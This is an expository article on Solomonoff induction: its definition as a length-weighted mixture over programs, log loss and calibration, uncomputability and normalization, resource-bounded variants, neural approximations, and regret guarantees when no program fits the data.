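# Solomonoff induction and its calibration when no program fits the data

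## Predicting a sequence with probabilities and programs

Solomonoff induction is a theoretical method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program that could have produced the data so far as a possible explanation and averages the programs' predictions, giving shorter programs more weight. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) worked out the idea around 1960. No real machine can carry it out in full because it requires infinite computing power, according to Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*. Researchers use it as an ideal against which to measure practical methods.

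Solomonoff induction is a controversial ideal. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that most philosophers of probability and most machine-learning theorists think every method of learning from experience rests on assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. Advocates of Solomonoff induction claim it is general enough to escape this limit. Whether they are right depends on how much we can trust the method's probabilities, and on what happens to those probabilities when its own assumption, that some program fits the data, is false.

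### One bit at a time

The source is whatever process generates a sequence of bits, each 0 or 1. Before each bit appears, a predictor uses the earlier bits to assign a probability that the next one will be 1. Sterkenburg defines a predictor as a function that takes any finite string of bits and returns probabilities for the two possible next bits, so its predictions for every possible history are fixed in advance.

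Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, show how to rewrite many other learning problems as sequence prediction. To teach a classifier, for instance, one writes down each item followed by its label, ending with an unlabelled item. The missing label is the next entry in the sequence. The source of a sequence can be random or deterministic. A fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever came before, while in a deck of cards in a known order the next card has probability 1.

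Someone who does not know the source can list hypotheses about it. Each hypothesis is a complete rule for the probability of the next bit, and each gets a prior weight, a number that expresses how plausible the hypothesis is before any data arrive. The weights sum to one, and the forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each bit, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave to that bit, then divides the results by their sum.

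Suppose there are two hypotheses, "fair", on which a 1 always has probability 0.5, and "loaded", on which it always has probability 0.8. Each starts with weight 0.5, so the forecast probability that the first bit is a 1 is 65%. If it is a 1, each weight is multiplied by the probability of a 1 on that hypothesis, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for "fair" and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for "loaded". Dividing by their sum, 0.65, gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62, and the forecast for the next bit rises to about 68%. A second 1 would raise the weight of "loaded" to 0.72. A 0 after that would lower it to 0.51, close to its starting weight, because a 0 has a probability of only 0.2 on "loaded".

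The division step in Bayes' rule makes the weights sum to one again after every bit, even if all the hypotheses predicted badly. The rule compares the hypotheses on the list only with one another, so one can end up with nearly all the weight just because the others were worse.

The hypotheses with positive prior weight form the hypothesis class. A prediction problem is realizable if its source is in the class. Otherwise, the problem is non-realizable and the class is misspecified. Rathmanner and Hutter write that to use the Bayesian framework, one must assume that the class contains the correct hypothesis. They give the example of a passer-by who sees police cars and an ambulance around an apartment block and thinks of a break-in, a murder or a drug bust. They add that one of the possible explanations is presumably correct, and the example depends heavily on that assumption.

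### What a forecast costs

The standard score for comparing predictors here is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. Log loss is measured in bits, where "bit" means a unit of loss rather than a symbol in the sequence.

| Probability given to the bit that occurred | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 |
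| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 |

Under logarithmic loss, extra confidence adds more loss when a forecast is wrong than it saves when the forecast is right. A forecaster who gives a 1 probability 60%, and so a 0 probability 40%, loses 1.32 bits if a 0 appears. A forecaster who gives the 1 probability 99% loses 6.64 bits, five times as much. If the 1 had appeared, the extra confidence would have saved only about 0.72 bits. A forecaster who gives probability zero to something that then happens has an infinite loss, which no later success can offset.

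Over many steps the effect is large. Suppose three forecasters each name the likelier bit on 100 steps and are right 90 times. The one who gives every forecast 90% loses about 47 bits in total, and the one who gives 99% loses about 68. The one who gives 99.9% loses 99.8 bits, barely better than the 100 bits anyone would lose by saying 50% every time. All three are equally good at picking the likelier bit, so their scores differ only because they claimed different levels of confidence.

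Regret is the total log loss of one predictor minus that of another on the same data, so the 99% forecaster has a regret of about 21 bits relative to the 90% one. Multiplying a predictor's step-by-step probabilities for the bits that occurred gives the probability it assigned to the whole string. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the total log loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. As Sterkenburg shows, regret is then the logarithm of a ratio between two such probabilities, which makes it convenient for theory. A regret of 10 bits means that one predictor assigned the observed string about a thousandth of the probability that the other did.

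### When 80% means 80%

Log loss rolls everything into one number. Calibration concerns something more specific, the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, then of the steps forecast at about 80%, about 80% come true in the long run, and the same holds at every other level. To check, one sorts the forecasts by the probability stated and counts. Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts:

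| Stated probability of a 1 | Forecasts | 1s that followed | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| 50% | 40 | 19 | 48% |
| 80% | 60 | 47 | 78% |
| 95% | 50 | 36 | 72% |

In the first three rows, the frequencies are close to the forecasts, and chance easily explains the gaps. In the last row, a calibrated forecaster would expect 47 or 48 ones, and 36 is far too few to be explained by chance. This forecaster is well calibrated up to 80% and overconfident above it, which a single average over all 200 forecasts would partly hide.

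Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. For the sequence 0101010101…, a forecaster could give a 50% probability at every step that the next bit is 1. Half the bits are 1s, so this forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts contain no information about which bit comes next, and the loss is one bit per step. A forecaster who noticed the alternation could give probabilities of 0% and 100% in turn, which would be equally well calibrated and have zero loss.

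We can distinguish the two forecasters by checking their calibration only on the steps that follow a 0. On these steps, the first forecaster still gives a 1 a probability of 50%, but a 1 comes every time. A rule that selects steps using only what came before them is called a selection rule. Calibration under many selection rules is a much stronger requirement than calibration over all steps together.

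Loss and calibration can also rank forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose the forecaster who says 99% and is right 90 times in 100 is predicting a sequence with as many 0s as 1s. That forecaster is badly calibrated, since predictions made at 99% should be right 99 times in 100, but has a log loss of only 68 bits. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated on the same sequence and has a log loss of 100 bits. So a forecaster can have a much lower log loss than a rival even when its stated probabilities don't match how often it is right.

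### Programs, machines and computable measures

Solomonoff's hypotheses are programs, so the theory needs an exact definition of what programs can do. The usual model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite list of instructions and unlimited memory. A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any input, finishes after finitely many steps with the right output.

Since a list of instructions is a finite text, all such lists can be numbered. A universal machine takes a number *i* and an input *x*, reconstructs the *i*-th machine and runs it on *x*. In the version used in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011), every machine has its own finite string of bits, and the universal machine behaves exactly like that machine after reading the string. This is roughly how an interpreter lets one computer run software written for another. From here on,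 a program is a finite input to one fixed universal machine that makes the machine output a sequence of bits, possibly with the help of further random input bits.

Some programs never finish, such as one that searches for an odd number divisible by two. The halting problem is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will end, and no program solves it. If some program did, we could compute a function *f*(*i*, *x*) that equals the output of program *i* on *x* when that run ends, and 0 when it does not. We could also compute *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *x*) + 1, which has a value for every *x*. Some program, say number *k*, would then compute *g*, and its runs would always end, so *f*(*k*, *k*) would equal *g*(*k*). But *g*(*k*) is *f*(*k*, *k*) + 1, a contradiction. Sterkenburg uses a similar argument to show that no program can list exactly those functions that are computable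 on every input. Solomonoff's search over all programs therefore has to include some that never finish, because no procedure can remove them all beforehand.

A measure μ assigns a probability to every finite bit string. The empty string gets probability 1, and the probabilities of the two one-bit extensions of any string *x* add up to the probability of *x*, so μ(*x*0) + μ(*x*1) = μ(*x*). For example, the uniform measure gives every string of length *t* the probability 2⁻ᵗ. Dividing μ(*x*1) by μ(*x*) gives the probability of a 1 after *x*, so a measure contains all of a predictor's forecasts. The "loaded" hypothesis gives 11 a probability of 0.64 and 110 a probability of 0.128, so its forecast of a 0 after two 1s is 0.128 / 0.64 = 0.2.

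A measure is computable if a program can calculate the probability of any string to any desired precision. Computable measures include the measure of every coin whose bias a program can calculate. They also include a measure for every sequence that a program can print in full, such as the binary digits of π, and this measure puts all its probability on that sequence. A computable measure can also combine predictable and random bits, as in Gács and Vitányi's example of a sequence with the binary digits of π in the even places and random bits in the odd ones.

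The same class can also be described using machines that turn random bits into data. A program can imitate the loaded coin by reading fair coin tosses as the digits of a binary fraction. It stops reading once it is clear whether the fraction is below 0.8, outputs a 1 if it is and a 0 if not, and starts again. Sterkenburg notes that the computable measures are exactly those produced by feeding fair coin tosses to machines that, with probability 1, never stop producing output. A program can therefore describe a random source by matching its probabilities, without predicting individual tosses.

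### Where the idea came from

Solomonoff studied physics at the University of Chicago, where he discussed induction with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a logic of probability. Gács and Vitányi recount an exchange from the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, proposed that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff replied that predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning did not seem to fit this description. McCarthy wondered whether a machine that had produced the beginning would produce a reasonable continuation if it kept running, and the discussion ended there.

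Solomonoff wrote a technical report in 1960 and then a long article in two parts. The abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) describes several models of prediction. One of them gives a sequence its prior probability according to the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Solomonoff also acknowledges in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". One basic difficulty was that if every string of *n* bits gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, the strings of each length together have weight 1, so the total over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff improvised his early remedies for this problem.

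Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied the rigorous framework in 1970 and 1971, using machines that avoid the infinite sum. Because some programs stop producing output, Levin's universal probability is only a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities of a string's two one-bit extensions can add up to less than the string's own probability. Solomonoff welcomed the framework apart from this shortfall. According to Gács and Vitányi, it bothered him, and he kept arguing for a corrected version in which the probabilities add up.

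The method's reputation rests largely on a theorem Solomonoff published in 1978, which shows that if the source follows a computable measure, the method's forecasts converge on the true probabilities. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi credits Solomonoff with partly solving the old problem of where the prior in Bayes' rule should come from, since one universal prior can replace any computable one with little loss of predictive accuracy.

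Gács and Vitányi note that the theorem's bound on the error holds only if the source's probabilities are computable. Sterkenburg considers it hard to evaluate whether nature always meets this condition. Searches that run on actual computers cover only a small part of the space of programs, so the corresponding condition is much easier to violate. When it is violated, the predictor still gives a probability before every bit, to any desired precision, which raises the question of how useful those probabilities are if no program describes the source.

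## How the search over programs works

Solomonoff induction defines its probabilities with an imaginary experiment in which a universal machine runs on random input. The probability of a string of data is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string.

### Random input and surviving programs

The experiment uses a monotone machine, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) define in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* as a computer with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape and a separate work tape. Further input can lengthen the output but cannot change what is already written, which suits data that arrive one bit at a time. The machine is also universal, so it can imitate every other monotone machine.

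The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose each input bit by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of *n* bits then comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is its weight.
2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the data.
3. Of these, count only the minimal programs, meaning those that no longer print all the data if we remove their last bit. Otherwise the sum would count the same program again with every possible string of irrelevant bits after it.
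4. Forecast a 1 with the share of the surviving weight whose output continues with a 1, and do the same for a 0.

In symbols, the universal mixture M gives a string *x* the probability

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*), summed over all minimal programs *p* whose output begins with *x*.

The forecast that a 1 follows *x* is the conditional probability

M(1 | *x*) = M(*x*1) / M(*x*).

Coin tossing favours short programs only indirectly, because more inputs begin with a given short program than with a given long one, as Rathmanner and Hutter explain. Suppose that all inputs of some large length *L* are equally likely. A program that needs only *n* bits works whatever the other *L* − *n* bits are, so it begins 2^(*L*−*n*) of the 2^*L* inputs, a share of 2⁻ⁿ. A program one bit shorter has twice that share.

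### A class of four programs

The following machine is far too simple to be universal, but the arithmetic is the same. It recognises only four programs:

- "repeat 0", with 4 bits and a weight of 2⁻⁴ = 32/512
- "repeat 01", with 5 bits and a weight of 2⁻⁵ = 16/512
- "copy the remaining input", with 3 bits and a weight of 2⁻³ = 64/512
- "0101 and then 1s", with 9 bits and a weight of 2⁻⁹ = 1/512

The copying program prints whatever coin tosses come after its own three bits. To print particular data it needs those data as input, so its weight halves with every new bit. Here are the surviving weights, in units of 1/512, as the data 010101 arrive:

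| Data so far | "repeat 0" | "repeat 01" | "copy" | "0101 and then 1s" | Total | Probability that a 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 16 | 64 | 1 | 113 | 81/113 (72%) |
| 0 | 32 | 16 | 32 | 1 | 81 | 48/81 (59%) |
| 01 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 33 | 25/33 (76%) |
| 010 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 25 | 4/25 (16%) |
| 0101 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 21 | 6/7 (86%) |
| 01010 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 1/18 (6%) |
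| 010101 | 0 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 33/34 (97%) |

After 0101, "repeat 01" still has all 16 of its units and continues with a 0. The copying program has used 3 + 4 = 7 bits and has 4 units left, of which 2 continue with a 0 and 2 with a 1. The single unit of "0101 and then 1s" continues with a 1. In total, 18 of the 21 units continue with a 0, so the probability of a 0 is 6/7.

The next bit, a 0, eliminates "0101 and then 1s". After 010101 the copying program has one unit left, split equally between 0 and 1, so a 0 gets 16.5 of the 17 remaining units, a probability of 33/34. The weight of "repeat 01" stayed the same throughout, and its forecasts came to dominate because the other programs were eliminated or lost weight.

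These numbers depend on the lengths of the programs, which depend on the machine. On another machine, "0101 and then 1s" might take 3 bits and "repeat 01" might take 9. After 0101, the forecast of a 0 would then be 3/69, or about 4%, instead of 86%. Two more bits of alternating data would remove most of this difference, but Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string, two universal machines can give probabilities whose ratio is as large as you like. Many researchers regard this dependence on the machine as a main challenge for the theory.

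### The sum over programs as a mixture of random sources

Three of the four toy programs print a fixed sequence, but the copying program behaves like a fair coin. The full search also contains many other programs that turn random input into random output with a particular pattern. A theorem describes exactly which random sources the search covers this way.

The theorem concerns lower semicomputable functions. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can print, for each input, a sequence of lower bounds that converges to the function's value. The program need not print how close the current bound is to that value. Every computable measure is lower semicomputable, and so are many semimeasures that no program can compute exactly.

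The proof that Wood and colleagues give begins by sorting the sum for M. Every program that makes the universal machine print something consists of the code *c* of some monotone machine *T*, followed by input for *T*. Grouping the programs by their codes gives

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *c*) × λ_T(*x*), summed over all monotone machines *T*,

where λ_T(*x*) is the probability that *T*, running on coin tosses, prints an output that begins with *x*. In the toy class, the copying program's code contributes 2⁻³ and the coin tosses print 0101 with probability 2⁻⁴, so the product is the 2⁻⁷ in the table.

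The functions λ_T are exactly the lower-semicomputable semimeasures, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Levin outlined the proof in 1970. To build a machine for a given semimeasure, one computes increasing lower bounds on its values and, each time the bound for a string rises, assigns more of the unused inputs to print that string. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives the construction in detail.

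M is therefore a Bayesian mixture over all lower-semicomputable semimeasures, with a positive weight for each. Conversely, if a program can approach the weights of such a mixture from below, some universal machine produces that mixture from coin tosses. Researchers had long known that the two definitions agree up to constant factors, and Wood and colleagues showed that they define exactly the same set of predictors. Sterkenburg calls the combined result a representation theorem, because it represents one class of predictors in several ways. The hypothesis class of the full search therefore contains every computable measure, not only fixed sequences. It includes the loaded coin and the sequence that alternates digits of π with random bits.

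The coin need not be fair. Sterkenburg proved that the set of predictors over all suitable universal machines stays the same if the coin lands heads 80% of the time, or if the input is drawn from any other computable measure that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. This weakens Rathmanner and Hutter's argument for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, which starts from equal weights for all inputs and arrives at a predictor that favours short programs. If an unfair coin produces the same predictors, with weights that do not depend on length alone, then the preference for short programs comes partly from how one chooses to describe the predictors. Sterkenburg concludes that the method succeeds because of dominance, meaning that M gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one hypothesis gives it. I find this persuasive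 as far as the theorems go, since their proofs use only dominance.

 

### Why noise is no obstacle

The theorem also answers the common objection that the method overfits. Every program in the sum for M(*x*) prints *x* exactly, so if the data come from a digital camera, each of these programs must reproduce all the random noise in the past images. Critics conclude that the method would discard a simple rule that describes the scene approximately, and base its forecasts on complicated programs that happen to match the noise.

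A program is eliminated when its output contradicts the data, but a program can consist of a simple rule followed by random input bits that the rule turns into noise. Such programs exist for every possible pattern of noise, so some survive whatever noise occurs. Their combined weight is the weight of the rule's code multiplied by the probability that the rule gives to the data. The method therefore judges a rule by both its simplicity and its fit, as any Bayesian mixture does.

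Suppose the code for a loaded rule, which gives a 1 with probability 0.8, is 50 bits longer than the code for copying coin tosses. The copying program then starts with 2⁵⁰ times as much weight. On typical data from the loaded coin, the log loss is about 0.72 bits per toss under the loaded rule and exactly 1 bit under copying. The loaded rule gains about 0.28 bits per toss, so it catches up after about 180 tosses. After 1,000 tosses it is ahead by about 228 bits, and the forecast probability of a 1 is very close to 80%.

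Programs that store the past noise and then continue arbitrarily also survive. Such a program has to contain the noise and an instruction for where the noise ends and what to print next, so it is usually longer than one that copies its input. In the toy class, "0101 and then 1s" has one unit of weight after 0101, while the copying program has four. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point about scientific hypotheses. A hypothesis that merely stores complex evidence is at least as complex as the evidence, so its prior weight is small.

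Noise slows the search because each noisy bit provides less evidence about which rule is right. The answer to the objection also requires a program that describes the noise, at least approximately, as a random source.

### Why no program can compute M

To calculate M(*x*) exactly, we would have to find every program that prints *x*. Since some programs never finish, we cannot run them one after another. We can run them all in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight to a running total once it has printed *x*. The total never falls, and it converges on M(*x*), so M is lower semicomputable. But we never learn how far the total is below M(*x*). A program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print *x*, and because of the halting problem no general procedure can tell us whether it will.

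No algorithm can compute M. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove this with a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument. If M were computable, a program could use it to print a sequence that contradicts M's forecasts.

The forecasts are even harder to approximate than M itself, because each one is a ratio of two quantities for which we have only lower bounds. Suppose a search through the toy class, given the data 0101, finds the copying program first. Its estimate that a 0 comes next is 2/4, or 50%. When it finds "repeat 01", the estimate rises to 18/20, or 90%. When it finds "0101 and then 1s", the estimate falls to 18/21, or 86%, even though neither total has decreased.

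Leike and Hutter prove that no other procedure can approach M's forecasts from below either, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. If such a procedure existed, a program could print 1s until the procedure's lower bound on the probability of another 1 passed 50%, then print a 0 and start again. Each run of 1s would end, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable, and on every computable sequence M's probability for the correct next bit approaches 1. The program would therefore print an infinite computable sequence on which M gives more than 50% to the wrong bit infinitely often, which contradicts this convergence.

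Solomonoff induction is only limit computable, which means that a program can print a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right forecast, but a later estimate isn't guaranteed to be better than an earlier one. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that we can interrupt at any time for a preliminary answer. The answer is close to the right one if the algorithm has run long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

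Sterkenburg doubts that this makes the ideal attainable. A forecaster must decide when to stop the calculation. If a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is an ordinary computable predictor, which cannot succeed on every computable sequence. If no program can make it, we cannot carry out the procedure.

### Leaking probability and how to restore it

Some programs print a finite string and then stop. If we add a fifth program to the toy class, "0101 and then stop", with a length of 9 bits and one unit of weight, the total weight after 0101 is 22 units. Programs with 18 of those units print 0 next, and programs with 3 print 1. The forecasts are therefore 82% for 0 and 14% for 1, and the remaining 4.5% is the weight of the program that has stopped. Because the forecasts can sum to less than 100%, M is a semimeasure and not a measure.

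Some of M(*x*) always leaks away to programs that print *x* and then stop. If *x* has *n* bits, then for any program that prints *x* and continues, there is another that runs the first until it has printed *n* bits and then stops. The second program is longer only by a fixed amount plus the length of a description of *n*. Wood and colleagues use this to show that after *n* bits, the share of M(*x*) that leaks away is at least a constant times 2^(−K(*n*)), where K(*n*) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for *n*. A number such as 2²⁰ has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, so this minimum is higher after 2²⁰ bits than after a typical nearby number of bits.

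Some researchers interpret the leak as the probability that the data will end. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that every prediction problem fits into a sequence of bits, because if it does, the sequence could also represent the end of the data.

Solomonoff's own remedy was normalization. At each step, one divides the two forecasts by their sum, so that they add up to one:

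M_norm(1 | *x*) = M(*x*1) / (M(*x*0) + M(*x*1)).

In the example, normalization turns 18/22 and 3/22 into 18/21 and 3/21, which are the original forecasts of 6/7 and 1/7, and keeps the ratio between them the same. Normalization never lowers the probability of a string. Leike and Hutter note that it therefore preserves dominance, and that the normalized version predicts just as well in Solomonoff's theorem.

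The drawback of normalizing M is that the result, M_norm, is not lower semicomputable. The normalized probabilities of all strings of a given length sum to one, so if M_norm were lower semicomputable, rising lower bounds for the other strings would give falling upper bounds for *x*. The upper and lower bounds for *x* would converge, making M_norm computable, which it is not. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* therefore recommends M for questions about algorithms and M_norm for questions about probability.

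One could instead remove every program that eventually stops printing. This requires knowing which programs will print forever, and Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines the resulting mixture is not even limit computable. One could also mix only the computable measures, which lose no probability. Solomonoff considered this in 1964 and knew that the mixture was not computable. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has already given up on computability should prefer M to this simpler mixture, whose assumption about the source is also easier to interpret.

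### Searches with limits on length and time

The search must be smaller to run on an actual computer, and the most direct way to shrink it is to limit the programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) defines a version of M that includes only programs of at most *L* bits, runs each for at most *s* steps and considers outputs of at most *n* bits. As all three limits grow, its values rise towards those of M.

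The remaining hypothesis class is the finite set of outputs that these short programs can print in time. This set is restrictive because the random bits that a program reads count towards its length. With a limit of 9 bits, the toy copying program can print only 6 bits of noise. Of the 128 possible strings of seven bits, only 0000000, 0101010 and 0101111 have a positive probability. Any other string causes an infinite log loss and leaves the predictor with no surviving programs, so it cannot make a forecast. Raising the limit takes far more computation, since there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits to try.

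Solomonoff suggested a time limit in 1964. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, develop the idea with a more useful class, which consists of all randomized machines with a description of *s* bits that generate their data within *t* steps. The random bits no longer count towards the description, so a short program can produce any amount of noise. They aim for a predictor that gets within a chosen distance ε of the true probabilities on all but a chosen fraction δ of its predictions.

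Hirahara and Nanashima show that this is possible in time polynomial in *t* if an efficient algorithm can estimate the length of the shortest fast program for a string. If the predictor is given the total number of steps in advance, a number of steps proportional to *s*/(ε²δ) is enough, but the running time then grows steeply as δ shrinks. Any predictor, however slow, needs at least about *s*/ε² + *s*/δ steps.

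Nobody has proved that such an estimation algorithm exists, and pseudorandom generators give a strong reason to doubt it. A secure generator expands a short secret key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. That string has a short, fast program, while a truly random string almost never does, so the estimation algorithm would be an efficient test that tells them apart. If secure generators exist, any efficient predictor must fail on some sources in the time-limited class, where a program fits the data but the predictor cannot find it in time.

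Hirahara and Nanashima also construct, without any unproven assumption, a family of efficient predictors that achieves any fixed accuracy on a source whenever some efficient algorithm can. In effect, this restricts the hypothesis class to efficiently predictable sources.

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, replaces the strict time limit with a penalty for running time. In its simplest form, a program's total penalty is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A program that takes a million steps to print the data has about the same weight as one that is 20 bits longer and takes a single step. This makes the forecasts computable, because very slow programs can contribute only negligible weight.

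The speed prior excludes no program outright, but a program's penalty grows with the time it takes to print the data. A program that takes 2ᵗ steps to print *t* bits incurs a penalty of *t* bits, the same loss as forecasting 50% for every bit. In practice, therefore, only programs that print their data quickly matter.

Context tree weighting is much faster still. It averages over variable-order Markov sources, in which the probability of the next bit depends only on the last few bits, and the number of bits that matter varies with the context. The method computes this average exactly and efficiently, but its class excludes sequences such as the binary digits of π, which a short program can print.

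Sterkenburg is sceptical about calling such methods approximations to Solomonoff induction. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and a set of limits under which that predictor is the limited version of M, so the label is little evidence of how good a method is. Every runnable version also loses the property that made M attractive, success on all computable sources.

### Neural networks trained on random programs

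Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to teach neural networks the search instead of running it for each new sequence. They generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine within fixed limits, and trained networks to minimise log loss when predicting the outputs. A network that minimises this loss perfectly on unlimited data would reproduce the forecasts of the normalized, limited version of M. It needs no explicit list of programs because each program's output appears in the training data roughly in proportion to the program's weight.

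Most purely random programs are uninteresting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also drew programs from a distribution that favours useful ones. In their programming language, BrainPhoque, this raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved, independently of Sterkenburg, that this change to the input distribution preserves universality under mild conditions.

Larger networks did better in the experiments, and large Transformers trained on program outputs carried over some of what they learned to other tasks. On variable-order Markov sources, the largest Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network with an internal memory) matched context tree weighting, the best possible predictor for that data. This shows that networks can learn to average over many hypotheses where we know the right answer. It is weaker evidence about the universal case, where no one can compute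 the ideal forecasts for comparison.

The hypothesis class behind the training data is the set of programs within the chosen limits on length, time and output. The trained network is a single fixed function from past bits to probabilities. It matches the average over that class only if it has enough capacity and training finds the right parameters. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

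Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much imperfect training can increase a network's prediction error. Let η be the network's excess log loss over the ideal mixture, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over the training distribution. For a source with weight *w* in the mixture, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most of order log(1/*w*), and imperfect training can add an error of order η/*w*. If the source's shortest program has 30 bits, so that *w* is about 2⁻³⁰, and η is only 0.001 bits, then log(1/*w*) is about 30 and η/*w* is about a million.

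Their proof that errors of this size can occur is simple. Suppose the mixture gives a probability of one in a billion to some beginning of a sequence that a program prints, and the predictor is changed to forecast 50% at every step after that beginning. These forecasts are useless, since the sequence is perfectly predictable, but each adds at most a billionth of a bit to the average loss. A predictor allowed an extra loss of a thousandth of a bit could therefore make a million of them, which would hardly change the training loss.

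The additional error, averaged over sources by training weight, is only on the order of η. If each source's weight in use is at most *C* times its training weight, the additional error is on the order of log *C* + *C*η. Li and Teng see this as a reason to generate extra training data for important but rare tasks. They also consider networks that learn from a finite sample. Such a network can assign probability zero to an event that never occurred in training, which can make the expected excess log loss infinite even if the network is very likely to have learned the mixture well.

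## What the search guarantees, with and without a fitting program

The guarantees for Solomonoff induction rest on dominance. If ν is a member of M's hypothesis class with prior weight *w*, then

M(*x*) ≥ *w* × ν(*x*) for every string *x*,

because M(*x*) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and *w* × ν(*x*) is one of them. This inequality limits M's regret whatever the source of the data. If some program also describes the source, it leads to a much stronger result, that M's forecasts approach the true probabilities.

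### A limit on regret for any data

Since regret is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, the regret of M relative to ν on any string *x* is

log₂(ν(*x*) / M(*x*)) ≤ log₂(ν(*x*) / (*w* × ν(*x*))) = −log₂ *w*.

Sterkenburg gives this short proof for a mixture over any countable class. The limit depends only on the rival's prior weight, so it is the same for data of any length, even if an adversary chooses them.

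In the toy class of four programs, "repeat 01" is 5 bits long, so the limit is 5 bits. On the data 010101, the mixture's six forecasts lose 2.7 bits in total, while "repeat 01" loses nothing. If the alternation continues forever, the mixture's total loss never reaches 3 bits. It stays far below the limit because the four prior weights add up to much less than one.

A rival with a 100-bit program has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so M loses at most 100 bits more than this rival does. Over a million steps, that is an average of at most 0.0001 extra bits per step. If the rival always gives the correct bit a probability of 100%, M gives it 50% or less on at most 100 steps, since M loses at least one bit on each of those steps.

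No other predictor can guarantee a much better limit against all rivals. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, so any predictor gives at least one of them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ or less and loses at least 100 bits on it. A program that contains that string and prints it loses nothing and is only slightly longer than 100 bits.

The limit applies to the total since the first bit, so M can fall behind by more than the limit over a later stretch. Suppose the 100-bit rival forecasts badly at first and is 1,000 bits behind M after 10,000 steps. If the rival then predicts perfectly, M can still lose up to 1,100 bits more than it from that point on under the inequality. In the full search, M usually adapts much sooner because the class, unlike some small classes, also contains programs that follow one rule for 10,000 steps and then switch to the rival's.

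The limit also depends on using log loss. Ebtekar (2022), in *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction*, asked on a mailing list whether the universal predictor matches every computable predictor on arbitrary data under other loss functions. Marcus Hutter replied that Bayesian mixtures still work under log loss, but other losses require a different way of combining the predictors.

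Tor Lattimore then gave a counterexample for forecasters who must name either 0 or 1 and lose a point for each mistake. For any forecaster who doesn't randomize, there is a sequence on which every guess is wrong. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is right on at least half of the first *T* steps, so the forecaster's regret is at least *T*/2. Log loss avoids this because a forecaster can hedge by stating a probability near 50%.

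### Programs as experts

The proof of the regret bound assumes nothing about where the data came from. The bound therefore holds whether we treat the programs as candidates for the truth or as experts that each forecast the next bit.

Treating programs as candidate truths requires assuming that nature is computable, or at least that it produces data with computable probabilities, whereas treating them as experts requires assuming only that rival prediction methods are computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, is not bound by the statistician's computability restrictions.

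Suppose an orb emits the decimal digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a particular universal machine halts when its program is chosen by coin tosses. No program can compute all of these digits. Bob has worked out the first two by hand, and they match the orb's. Alice, who uses Solomonoff induction, gave those two digits a probability of about 1 in 100, so she has lost about 6.6 bits.

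Bob is now convinced that he knows what the orb is doing, and he is right. But he can't calculate its later digits, so he predicts them no better than Alice does. Like her, he has to give each possible digit a probability of 10%.

Bob could instead run a long calculation on the orb's past digits to forecast which theorems mathematicians will prove. Enough digits of the constant determine which short programs halt, and many mathematical conjectures amount to the claim that some program never halts. But Bob's calculation is itself a program that turns past data into forecasts, so Alice's mixture includes it, and her total loss exceeds his by at most the length of his program. If the orb's digits were false, the calculation might never finish, but M's class includes programs that stop producing output, so it still includes Bob's method.

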